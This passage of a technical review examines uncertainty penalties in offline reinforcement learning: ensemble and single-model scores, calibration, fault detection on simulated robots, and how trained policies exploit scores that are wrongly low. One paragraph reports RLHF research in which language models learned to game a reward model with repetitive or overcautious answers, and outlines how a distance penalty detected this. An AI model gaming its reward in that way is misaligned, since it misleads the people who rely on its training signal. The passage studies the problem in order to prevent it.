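where a_π is the policy's action, a is the logged one and μ is a setting. If M is 1, the weight on imitation is zero and the policy is free to seek value. With μ = 0.5, the weight rises to 6.4 as M falls to 0. This avoids a fault of TD3+BC, which pulls the policy towards whichever logged action is in the current training batch, even if the policy has chosen a better action that appears elsewhere in the log.

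TD3-BST averaged 87.9 on six tasks in which a simulated ant must navigate a maze. TD3+BC averaged 27.3, and MSG, an ensemble method with up to 64 value networks, averaged 83.8. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt did not tune TD3-BST for each dataset, a practice they criticize because it usually requires running candidate policies in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. TD3-BST still trains two value networks, and replacing these with ten independent ones improved results moderately.

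Like a penalty, TD3-BST's certainty M fails when it underestimates uncertainty. If M is wrongly 1 for a bad action, the weight on imitation is zero whatever the value of μ. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this affects ordinary penalties. A small penalty weight λ lets the policy exploit overestimated values, while a large λ drives it towards regions where the uncertainty estimate is wrongly low.

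Deep-SPIBB, an alternative to a value penalty, limits how far the policy may depart from the logged behaviour, allowing larger departures where uncertainty is low. Setting the limit to zero recovers the logged behaviour, however bad the uncertainty estimate is. With the same ensemble uncertainty estimates, deep-SPIBB consistently outperformed a value penalty on two simple control tasks and on Atari games. This suggests that a robot with unreliable uncertainty estimates needs a safe default, such as driving the way people drove it.

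### Successors in 2026

Newer methods use other kinds of models. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes uncertainty in an energy-based dynamics model, which assigns a number to each possible next state instead of predicting a mean and variance. The paper reports better overall results on 12 D4RL datasets than several other methods, including MOBILE.

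*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty for a diffusion model, which predicts a sequence of future states by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Training an ensemble of these models would take too much computation, so the method measures uncertainty in a different way.

*Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies a diffusion model to the policy. Its method, DUAL, estimates epistemic uncertainty from the policy network with a Laplace approximation, which treats the uncertainty in the trained weights as Gaussian. DUAL uses this estimate after offline training to balance exploration against reward as new data come in, so its improved returns are partly evidence about exploration.

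### What else could explain the scores

The table shows average D4RL scores for the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets and for the three random ones. EDAC trains an ensemble of many value networks. The scores come from papers that used different training lengths and tuning, so small differences mean little. GELATO's results are missing because its paper reports returns on a different scale.

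| Method | Ensemble | Nine datasets | Random datasets | Other possible reasons for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | Value networks | 87.8 | 28.8 | Behaviour cloning; spread of the ensemble |
| NUNO, true rewards | None in the dynamics model | 94.7 | 51.2 | Built-in physics; tuning per dataset; best score during training |
| NUNO, learned rewards | None in the dynamics model | 94.9 | 44.7 | The same |
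| TD3-BST | Two value networks | 91.2 | – | Behaviour cloning |
| GELATO | Decoders | – | – | Ensemble included in the distance |
| TD3+BC | Two value networks | 74.2 | 6.9 | No uncertainty score |
| MOBILE | Dynamics models | 96.7 | 29.7 | Ensemble method |
| EDAC | Value networks | 93.5 | 23.4 | Ensemble method |

On the nine datasets, single-model methods score about as well as ensembles but do not clearly beat them. This is useful for a designer who wants to learn a good policy from logged data with little compute.

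A good D4RL result is much weaker evidence for using the score as a gate. As with exploration bonuses, a policy can earn a high return even if the score is far too low in places the finished policy avoids. D4RL also tests each policy in the same simulator that produced the log, so a good result is like driving well in building A after training on logs from building A.

### Spectral normalization changes training by itself

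Spectral normalization can also raise returns for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu and colleagues, 2021) found that applying it to value networks strongly improved performance. After tests on many architectures, the paper attributed the benefit to changes in optimization rather than to a smoother value function. In its account, the normalization acts as a good schedule for the training steps. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) matched the improvement, and sometimes exceeded it, by changing only the optimizer.

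Spectral normalization can greatly increase returns in deep networks. In *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained controllers from camera images on simulated tasks with a maximum return of 1,000. None of the controllers computed an uncertainty score. On five tasks with one learning algorithm, a small network averaged 721. A deeper network with residual connections averaged 41, and adding spectral normalization to it raised the average to 863.

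Bjorck and colleagues trace the failure to how such controllers learn. The policy improves by following the gradient of the value network, and this gradient can grow with every layer it passes through. Limiting each layer's largest singular value keeps the gradient from exploding.

Some methods add spectral normalization to the value network so that they can compute a distance-aware score on its features. The normalization may raise their returns even if the score is useless, so a fair test needs a control with the same normalized network and no penalty. DARL avoids this problem because it normalizes only the random network that computes the score, and that network is never trained.

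## Measured agreement between the score and the true error

Comparing an uncertainty score with the actual error in each state directly tests whether the score is accurate, which returns cannot show. Few researchers have done this for single-model scores in control, so much of the evidence below comes from ensembles or ordinary regression.

### Finding the true error

To test a dynamics model, a researcher loads a state and an action into the simulator, runs it for one step and measures how far the true next state is from the predicted one. To test a value function, the researcher starts the simulator many times from the same state, follows the policy to the end of each run and averages the discounted returns. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the true value, with its own error. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 16 runs is typically off by 2.5, so the test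 can't reliably detect value errors smaller than that. Both tests require resetting the system to an exact state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot.

Four measures then summarize how well the scores match the errors:

- Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the order of the scores with the order of the errors. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated.
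- Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the relation is to a straight line, so a few very large errors can dominate it.
- AUROC can also measure how well a score detects large errors, once a cutoff separates large errors from small ones.
- Calibration concerns the size of the score. If the score is meant to be the standard deviation of a Gaussian error, 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two. The share that actually does is the coverage.

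The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists sharpness alongside coverage. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted intervals are, and it matters because very wide intervals cover almost every error but are useless to a controller.

### One large error among a hundred

In this made-up example, a dynamics model predicts the delivery robot's position at 100 places. The score estimates the largest likely error, in millimetres.

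| Place | Actual error (mm) | Score (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| … | … | … |
| 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Wet floor | 2,000 | 1 |

The score puts the first 99 places in perfect order but gives the wet floor, which has the largest error, the lowest value of all. Spearman's ρ is still 0.94, the AUROC for detecting the ten largest errors is 0.90, and 99% of the errors are within the predicted limit. Only Pearson's r, at −0.03, clearly reflects this failure. A gate that stopped the robot at the wet floor would also stop it at every other place. Feature collapse can produce this pattern by giving the wet floor the same features as a familiar carpet.

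A low correlation can also be misleading, because even a perfect score would not rank the errors exactly. If two states have Gaussian errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the second state has the larger error only about 70% of the time.

### Ensemble penalties against true dynamics error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six penalties with the true error of learned dynamics models. All six were computed from ensembles, usually of seven networks. The comparison used two simulated robots from D4RL, the half-cheetah and the hopper.

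In their first test, they trained the models on one log and measured the errors on logs from other policies. The second test was closer to how offline learning fails. They trained policies inside the model without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They recorded the states and actions that these policies produced in the model, loaded each state-action pair into the simulator, and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

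The table gives Spearman's ρ between penalty and error for four of the six penalties, averaged over the training logs.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other logs | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
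| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines disagreement with predicted noise, agreed best with the true error overall. But its correlation on the half-cheetah dropped from 0.82 to 0.61 when the states came from policies that exploited the model. Pearson's r was lower throughout, at 0.52 to 0.64 for this penalty.

Errors came in spikes rather than simply building up along a rollout, and the model often returned to accurate predictions after a spike. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well each penalty detected the largest errors. For the top 1% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25, meaning that, averaged over detection rates, only about a quarter of the steps it flagged were real spikes. The AUROC was high despite these false alarms because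 ordinary steps outnumber spikes by 99 to 1.

### Distance from the data is a different target

Lu and colleagues then used the same penalties to detect steps far from the logged data, measuring distance in a straight line to the nearest logged state-action pair. The ensemble standard deviation detected the farthest 10% of steps with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the 10% with the largest dynamics error. For the top 1%, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.90 for distance and 0.93 for dynamics error.

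The better penalties followed the model's error more closely than they followed distance. In a single hopper rollout, the model's predictions were wrong at one point where the states closely resembled the log, and accurate at another where the states were unlike it. A score based on distance alone would underestimate the error in the first case and overestimate it in the second. In offline learning, overestimating the error would keep the policy away from states where the model is reliable, and Lu and colleagues suggest that learning from such states may be part of why model-based methods succeed.

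This doesn't show that distance is a worse predictor of error than ensemble disagreement, because distance served only as something to detect, not as a competing penalty. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, did turn distance into a penalty. They score each simulated step by

u = log(1 + distance to its nearest neighbours in the dataset),

where a step consists of the state, the action and the predicted next state. Including the predicted outcome helps with the first of the hopper's two cases. If the model predicts something implausible after a familiar action, the step as a whole lies far from the data.

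Qiao and colleagues report that this score estimates uncertainty more accurately than the usual ensemble penalties on D4RL datasets. They use an ensemble for the dynamics model, but only to improve predictions. The result is encouraging for distance scores, but it covers only raw state variables such as joint positions and velocities, not learned features that could collapse.

### The right order at the wrong size

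Singh (2026) found in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that the uncertainty score of RWM-U, a dynamics model for a four-legged robot, ranked errors well but was far too small. RWM-U is an ensemble of five output branches on one shared network, so it takes less compute than five separate networks. Its penalty is the standard deviation of the five predictions.

Over 100 predicted steps, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. But in the released model, only 4.6% of errors were within one standard deviation, instead of the expected 68%. This is partly because RWM-U feeds the average of the five predictions back to every branch at each step, so the disagreement mostly doesn't accumulate over the rollout, while the errors do. When Singh let each branch continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The branches also share a network, which limits their disagreement to information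 that the network has kept.

The penalty is too small by a factor that depends on how far ahead the model predicts, so a single larger weight λ would not correct it at every horizon. Singh fitted a separate correction for each horizon, which restored the coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, so errors beyond two standard deviations were still too common. These measurements cover one robot, one gait and ten 20-second recordings, and Singh did not train a policy with the penalty.

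### Nine faults on a lunar lander

A deployed controller also faces faults in its sensors and motors. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) injected nine kinds of fault into LunarLander, a small simulated task in which a craft must land using three engines. The controller, a trained DQN, received eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. Each detector learned what was normal from 30 undisturbed flights, then scored 20 flights per fault, with the fault starting at step 166 of 500.

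Two of the eight detectors are classic distance-aware scores. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average of the data, scaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Kernel density places a small bump on every training point and treats a location as unfamiliar if the bumps add up to little there. Another detector computes statistics such as the average and slope over a window of recent steps. PEDM uses an ensemble of dynamics models, but its score is the gap between the actual next state and the closest of their sampled predictions. The other four use ensemble disagreement, the error in reconstructing an input from a compressed version, a running sum of deviations, and the rate at which similar trajectories diverge.

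The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault and the average number of steps before it raised an alarm. An average of 334, the maximum, means that it never raised one.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensors dropping to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
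| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Engine stuck on one command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Changed effect of the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

Averaged over all nine faults, the AUROC was 0.87 for PEDM, 0.84 for window statistics, 0.73 for kernel density, 0.72 for ensemble disagreement and 0.65 for Mahalanobis distance. Kernel density did about as well as ensemble disagreement without needing an ensemble.

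A high AUROC did not guarantee a prompt alarm. PEDM's alarm threshold was the highest score it had given to held-out normal data, so it often reacted very late or not at all. When all movements were scaled up, window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM, at 0.899, but raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. Detection also depended on fault size. PEDM's AUROC was 0.93 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, but only 0.61 when they were 15% too large.

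Mittag and colleagues calculated AUROC by comparing each faulty flight with an undisturbed one at the same time steps. This removes a serious bias, because many scores drift during a normal flight. Even without a fault, the detector based on diverging trajectories distinguished late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Its average AUROC over the nine faults fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the comparison used matching time steps.

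### Faults that leave every state looking normal

A score computed from single states cannot detect delayed observations. If the delay is k steps, the monitor receives the old state s_{t−k} instead of s_t, so it outputs u(s_{t−k}), the same score it would have given k steps earlier without the delay. No threshold can separate the delayed case from the normal one, however good the distance measure is. For example, if a delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second and its camera images arrive half a second late, every image shows an ordinary corridor, but the robot is half a metre further along than the image shows.

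Detecting a fault such as delayed observations requires comparing an action with the states before and after it. When an engine fires, the craft's speed should change on the next step, but with delayed observations the change appears later. PEDM can detect this because it compares the actual next state with the one it predicted for that action. Ensemble disagreement can't detect it directly because it compares the members' predictions with each other, not with the actual next state. An elliptical or nearest-neighbour score on the current state and action has the same limitation. These scores detect unfamiliar inputs, but not a change in how the environment responds to familiar ones.

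In the benchmark, the researchers altered the recordings after the flights, so the controller never acted on the delayed observations. On a real craft, a delay would disturb the steering and might eventually lead to unusual states. The stuck engine did lead to such states, and kernel density did well there because it detected the strange positions and speeds rather than the fault itself.

The low figure for the main engine may partly reflect how the benchmark labels its data. The benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as abnormal, but the fault has an effect only when the main engine fires. If the engine fired on 30% of those steps, a detector that was perfect on them and no better than chance on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.65.

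*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) found a similar pattern in seven simulated environments. Its detectors were all based on prediction error, and their average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for changes in dynamics such as wind, gravity or weaker motors. The changes in dynamics, though harder to detect, also tended to reduce the controllers' rewards more. Alarms went off at roughly 10% of normal time steps, far too often for practical use. Using one prediction model instead of five lowered the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.82.

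Both benchmarks measure whether a detector flags a fault, but not whether its score matches the size of the resulting error. OOD-RL-Bench also tests only one controller in one environment, and its Mahalanobis and density scores don't use a neural network's features.

### Regression with a known answer

Ordinary regression allows a stricter test of single-model scores. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs themselves, from random functions with known noise. They could therefore calculate which functions were still plausible after a model had seen its training data. The correct epistemic uncertainty at an input is the prediction's expected squared error over those functions, leaving out noise:

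(variance of the plausible functions) + (their mean − the model's prediction)².

The second term is positive if the model's prediction is off-centre, for example because the network was too small or badly trained. The 312 tasks varied in type of function, noise and data coverage, and each was repeated with ten random seeds.

The 17 methods' average rank correlations with this target ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. A version of SNGP that also models varying noise was among the best, at 0.65. Deep kernel learning without spectral normalization reached only 0.38. The two methods also have different output layers, so the gap does not measure the effect of spectral normalization alone.

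Wizgall and colleagues isolated that effect better in a separate experiment, which added spectral normalization to eight other neural-network methods. For the four that compute uncertainty from a single network's features, the correlation rose by 0.10 to 0.11. Stronger weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small, raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalization did not improve the uncertainty estimates of ensembles, which depend on disagreement rather than on distances within one network. This is good evidence that preserving distances makes single-model scores more accurate, at least in networks with up to four residual blocks.

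Every method's score tracked the variance term more closely than the full expected error, so the scores reflected the lack of data better than the model's own mistakes. The scores agreed only weakly with the squared error for the one function that had generated the data, as expected if a prediction can be right by luck.

A test on wine shows where distance stops helping. The methods were trained on chemical measurements of white wine, then tested on detecting red wine by its higher uncertainty. The second column of results includes only red and white wines at equal Mahalanobis distance from the training data.

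| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Distance to 10 nearest neighbours | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained on both wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The classifier's result shows that the matched wines still differ clearly in their combinations of measurements, though not in their overall distance from the data. SNGP's ability to detect this difference fell almost to chance, while the ensemble kept some ability but remained far below the classifier. Within the white wines, SNGP's scores had followed the correct uncertainty much better than the ensemble's, but this advantage near the data did not carry over to this kind of novelty.

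### Measurements that are still missing

These regression tasks lack the moving targets and policy-chosen states of value learning, so a correlation of 0.65 may not carry over to control.

In control, every existing test of a score that uses a single network, or similarly little computation, has an important gap. DEVOTE reports a correlation with value error, but its score is built from eight random priors. The Coin Flip Network's test compared counts, not errors, and only at visited states. DARL's noise test did not measure value error, and the reactor study's held-out runs resembled its training data.

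The largest gap in the evidence is for scores computed on a value network's own features, such as an elliptical score or SNGP's variance. Camera input, where feature collapse is a greater danger, is another gap, since Lu and colleagues, Singh, and Mittag and colleagues all worked with short lists of state variables.

Researchers could fill much of both gaps with a simulator. They could freeze a trained controller, start it from familiar and unfamiliar states, and compare its value estimates with the average return over many runs. Scoring the same states with a single network and with an ensemble would show how much accuracy the single network loses. The results should include the largest errors among the states with the lowest scores, since a few of these states can have large errors even when the overall correlation is 0.94.

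## What happens when a policy is optimized against the penalty

Training on penalized reward steers a policy towards states with a large error and a low score, even if such states are rare in a random sample. In the example of 100 places, the score's rank correlation with the error was 0.94, yet the wet floor had both the largest error and the lowest score. If all 100 places offered the same reward, a policy trained with that score as a penalty would choose the wet floor.

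### The arithmetic of selection

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) points out that errors in reward estimates can lead us to rank policies incorrectly. An uncertainty penalty guards against this, but the uncertainty is also an estimate, so choosing the policy with the highest penalized reward favours policies whose uncertainty is underestimated.

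Suppose the delivery robot can choose among 1,000 actions that are equally good and equally uncertain. The reward estimates are exact, but each action's uncertainty score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The robot picks the action with the highest penalized reward, which here is the one with the lowest score. On average, the lowest of 1,000 normal draws is about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen action's score is too low by that amount.

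The gap is 1.5 standard deviations with 10 actions and 4.9 with a million. A network tends to make similar errors on similar actions, so 1,000 actions may count as far fewer independent ones, which would make the gap smaller. But training tries many actions, which makes the gap larger, and it is larger still if very large errors are more common than the normal distribution predicts.

In this example the robot becomes overconfident but does not choose a worse action, because all the actions are equally good. Now suppose 999 actions have an accurate score of 1, while one dangerous action has a score of 0.5 when it should have 10. A random check of ten actions would miss the dangerous one 99% of the time, but a policy that maximizes penalized reward would pick it.

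### Directions without a penalty

Feature collapse adds a systematic error to these random ones. If moving an action in some direction δ does not change the output of the feature map h, the score stays the same however far the action moves.

Many policies learn by following the gradient of the penalized value with respect to the action. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h. The penalty's slope along δ is linear in Jδ, so it is zero if h does not change along δ. The penalty then does not offset a rise in predicted reward along δ, and increasing the penalty weight does not help because the weight multiplies zero.

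The predicted reward can rise along δ only if it depends on something the score's features don't capture. A value network that uses exactly the same features predicts no gain along δ, so the policy has no incentive to move that way, though it may drift. The risk is greater when the score uses compressed or separately trained features, like those that failed to register a 3-centimetre shift in the robot gripper's position reading. An ensemble has the same problem only in directions to which all its members are insensitive.

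An elliptical score also permits extrapolation along directions that the data cover well. In the earlier example, 100 corridor samples with features (1,0) gave a score of 0.10. Suppose the estimated value there is 0.5 and the penalty is twice the score, leaving 0.3. An action with features (10,0) then has an estimated value of 5 and a penalty of 2, leaving 3. Value and penalty grow in the same proportion, so the penalty never exceeds the value, however far the action is from the data. This extrapolation is correct if value is linear in the features, but training a network does not guarantee that. The nearest-neighbour distance for the same action would be 9, and a penalty of twice that distance would outweigh the extra value.

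Language models provide a practical example of a direction that some features don't capture. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer, and a language model trained against it may learn to produce answers that score well but are repetitive or overcautious. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with a bottleneck meant to keep only information relevant to preferences. They used the bottleneck features to measure each answer's Mahalanobis distance from answers the language model gave before it was trained against the reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers. They did not see this pattern in an ordinary reward model's features, so a distance penalty on those features would probably have done little to discourage such answers.

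Llama2-7B trained with the bottleneck distance as a penalty won 39% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost 16%, but on a set of general instructions it won 29% and lost 28%. GPT-4 both labelled the exploitative answers and judged the comparisons, so the labels and judgments are not fully independent.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also penalizes uncertainty computed from one reward model, but it uses the model's ordinary last-layer features and argues that they carry enough information. The finding about ordinary features gives some reason to doubt this.

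### Direct tests of single-model penalties

Few experiments examine how a policy exploits a density, GP or nearest-neighbour penalty. The reactor study comes closest for GPs. Its GP with a squared-exponential kernel had accurate intervals on held-out data, but the controllers trained with it left the region covered by the logs unless the penalty was very large.

Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, studied planners that adjust a whole sequence of actions by following the gradient of penalized reward. They used a smoothed squared distance to the data,

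d_σ(x)² = −σ² log Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) + constant,

which approaches half the squared distance to the nearest logged point as σ shrinks. They prove that minimizing it while gradually reducing σ almost always leads to a logged point. An ensemble offers no such guarantee, because its members can agree by chance far from the data and trap the planner there.

In Suh and colleagues' one-dimensional comparison, smoothed distance, a GP and a two-network ensemble all underestimated the true error to some degree. With distance, the underestimate is at least bounded if one knows how fast the model's error can grow away from the data. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating that rate from pairs of logged points, but points logged only on dry floors can't be used to estimate how abruptly the error rises on a wet one.

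Computing distances to every logged point is slow, so the method, SGP, trains a network to predict the gradient of the smoothed distance, which gives up the exact guarantee. SGP swung up a simulated pole on a cart at a much lower true cost than planners using ensembles. In a task where each action was a 32-by-32-pixel image, the ensemble planner got stuck on unrealistic images, while SGP's plans stayed realistic and worked when carried out.

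A score can also separate familiar from unfamiliar actions without effectively guiding a policy back to the familiar ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) found that random network distillation (RND) performed poorly as an offline penalty and used an autoencoder's reconstruction error instead. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues found in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) that RND distinguished logged actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks, but that a policy trained with the same score still performed badly.

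To find out why, they removed the value network and trained policies mainly to minimize the RND score. Logged actions have the lowest scores, so the policies should have learned to imitate them. With most designs of the fixed random network, the score stayed far too high, and the policy's distance from the logged actions sometimes grew. Policies imitated the log successfully only with a design in which the state rescales and shifts the features computed from the action.

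The full method, SAC-RND, then scored about as well on D4RL's locomotion tasks as EDAC, which can need up to 50 value networks. However, the results depended heavily on the network's design. Changing only how the trained network combined state and action made the average score on six datasets range from 67 to 100. Nikulin and colleagues also warn that a trained network larger than the fixed one can match it even on unfamiliar inputs, which would make the penalty on those inputs too low.

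None of these studies tracks the gap between the score and the true error during policy training.

### The ANYmal penalty sweep

The clearest test of penalty size used an ensemble. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a dynamics model on logs from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and then trained walking policies inside the model. They estimated uncertainty as the variance across five output branches on one shared recurrent network, a design much like that of the model in which Singh found the right ranking at the wrong scale. In a test on recorded motion, the variance rose with the prediction error.

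They subtracted λ times this variance from the reward and tried several values of λ:

- At 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors. Under the true dynamics, the robot often collided with things or failed to walk.
- At 1.0, the robot walked well, and performance in the model matched performance under the true dynamics.
- At 2.0 or more, the robot stood still or made only small, ineffective movements.

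The working value was thus within a factor of two of values that failed on either side. When the weight was too low, the failing policies still earned high reward inside the model, so that reward could not be used to detect the failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weight may need tuning for each task, which is hard to do without trying policies on the robot.

The sweep does not show whether the failures at low λ came from states with falsely low scores, because a penalty that is too weak lets a policy exploit model errors even if every score is accurate. The search was extensive, with settings that allow about a billion simulated steps in a model trained on 6 million recorded steps.

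### Failure with a perfect dynamics model

A policy can also exploit errors in a quantity that the penalty does not measure. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned dynamics model in such methods with the true simulator, which reduced the penalties to zero because they measure uncertainty about the dynamics. Most of the policies collapsed, even though this change removed all model error.

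This happens because these methods generate practice data from short rollouts, often of one to five steps, that start from logged states. The rollouts are short to keep model errors from building up. Suppose the delivery robot's log covers only a corridor and each rollout lasts two steps. The robot can reach the lift after one step, but it can reach the upper floor only after two.

Training uses the estimated value of the upper floor to update the value of the lift, but it never updates the upper floor's own value because no rollout continues from there. If the initial estimate is too high, the policy heads for the upper floor and training never corrects the error. With γ = 0.99, an error at the end of a five-step rollout still has 96% of its size after passing back four steps.

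The table averages D4RL scores over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. The middle column applies to every method whose only safeguard is a dynamics penalty. RAVL, the remedy proposed by Sims and colleagues, uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value networks.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 87.7 |
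| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 97.0 |

The problem barely affected the half-cheetah on two of its three datasets. Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple two-dimensional task by supplying correct values only at the edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of just 0.4% of states during training and completely fixed the policy.

Exaggerated rewards cannot explain the failure with learned dynamics either. Without a penalty, estimated values for the walker grew beyond 10 billion, although rewards averaged about 4 per step in both the model and the simulator. At γ = 0.99, such rewards add up to only about 400.

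Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties work on D4RL mainly by accidentally discouraging edge-of-reach states. The true-dynamics experiment is strong evidence that these penalties do more than correct for model error. The direct evidence that they work by discouraging edge-of-reach states is weaker, because MOPO's penalty correlated only 0.27 to 0.49 with disagreement among value networks. The dynamics models learned on D4RL are also unusually accurate, so dynamics errors may matter more on other tasks.

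A distance-to-data penalty does not depend on the model's accuracy, so it would not become zero even if the dynamics model were perfect. It might therefore still keep a policy away from edge-of-reach states, but Sims and colleagues did not test such a penalty.

### Testing the remedies

Increasing the penalty weight is the simplest response, but the ANYmal sweep shows its drawback. A larger weight also makes the policy exploit errors in the reward estimate less and errors in the score more, so the score becomes less reliable as a warning. Suppose the reward estimates and scores for the 1,000 actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, the chosen action's reward estimate is too high by 2.3 on average, and its score is too low by 2.3. With λ = 10, the reward estimate is too high by only 0.3, but the score is too low by 3.2.

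Shorter rollouts limit how far model errors can accumulate, but they create edge-of-reach states. NUNO instead stops a rollout when its accumulated distance score is too high. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also stops a rollout when it enters an unfamiliar region, and its analysis applies a penalty to that step as large as the greatest possible value. The policy then gains nothing by entering the region, provided the score flags the region as unfamiliar. The guarantee still assumes that the score bounds the error everywhere else.

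Staying close to the data reduces opportunities for exploitation but also limits useful extrapolation. SGP averaged 52.9 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 44.4 for plain behaviour cloning and 31.2 for MOPO. On the medium walker data, however, SGP scored 36.2, while behaviour cloning scored 75.3.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid uncertainty estimates altogether. Their method, RAMBO, alternates between improving the policy and changing the dynamics model so that the policy's value falls. The model minimizes

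λV − (average log-likelihood of the logged steps),

where V is the policy's value in the model. The likelihood term keeps the model accurate on the data, while outside the data the model is free to predict bad outcomes. In theory, the worst model that fits the data gives a lower bound on the policy's true value, as long as the true dynamics are among the models considered. RAMBO only approximates this search, and its value network guides both the policy and the adversarial model, so both inherit its errors.

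RAMBO averaged 68.9 on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 57.9 without the adversarial training. This is good evidence that the adversary helped, although results on some datasets were best without it. The comparison with MOPO is less reliable because Rigter and colleagues list an average of 34.5 for MOPO, while Sims and colleagues list 70.3 on the same datasets, slightly above their figure for RAMBO. In six ant mazes, RAMBO averaged 11, compared with 63 for the best method without a dynamics model.

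*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets ordinary uncertainty penalties as a soft form of such worst-case training. Lin, Wang and Zheng consider the strict worst case too conservative in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026). They take the most pessimistic models from an ensemble and give more weight to those predicting lower values. For example, if three models predict 2, 4 and 6, one setting of the weights gives 2.9, between the worst case of 2 and the average of 4.

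Scoring values as well as dynamics addresses the edge-of-reach problem most directly. RAVL trains an ensemble of 10 value networks on most datasets and 30 on one, and needs no dynamics penalty on the locomotion tasks. Sims and colleagues found that, on tasks with camera images, the value ensemble worked better with a dynamics penalty than without one.

The table gives averages over the 12 locomotion datasets as Sims and colleagues list them. All five methods learn an ensemble of dynamics models, so the comparison does not test single-model scores.

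| Method | Main safeguard | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Penalty on predicted noise | 70.3 |
| COMBO | Lower values for unfamiliar inputs | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | Adversarial dynamics model | 67.7 |
| MOBILE | Penalty on the spread of next-state values | 80.0 |
| RAVL | Lowest estimate from several value networks | 77.3 |

SAC-RND is the closest single-model counterpart to RAVL because it subtracts its novelty score from the value of the next action. But SAC-RND learns from logged steps without a dynamics model, so its results do not show whether the score would prevent edge-of-reach failures.

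### A gate the policy was never trained against

Training a policy against a score makes that score less reliable as a gate. The trained policy tends to visit states where the score is low, including those where it is wrongly low, so the gate fails to trigger in some of the states where it should intervene.

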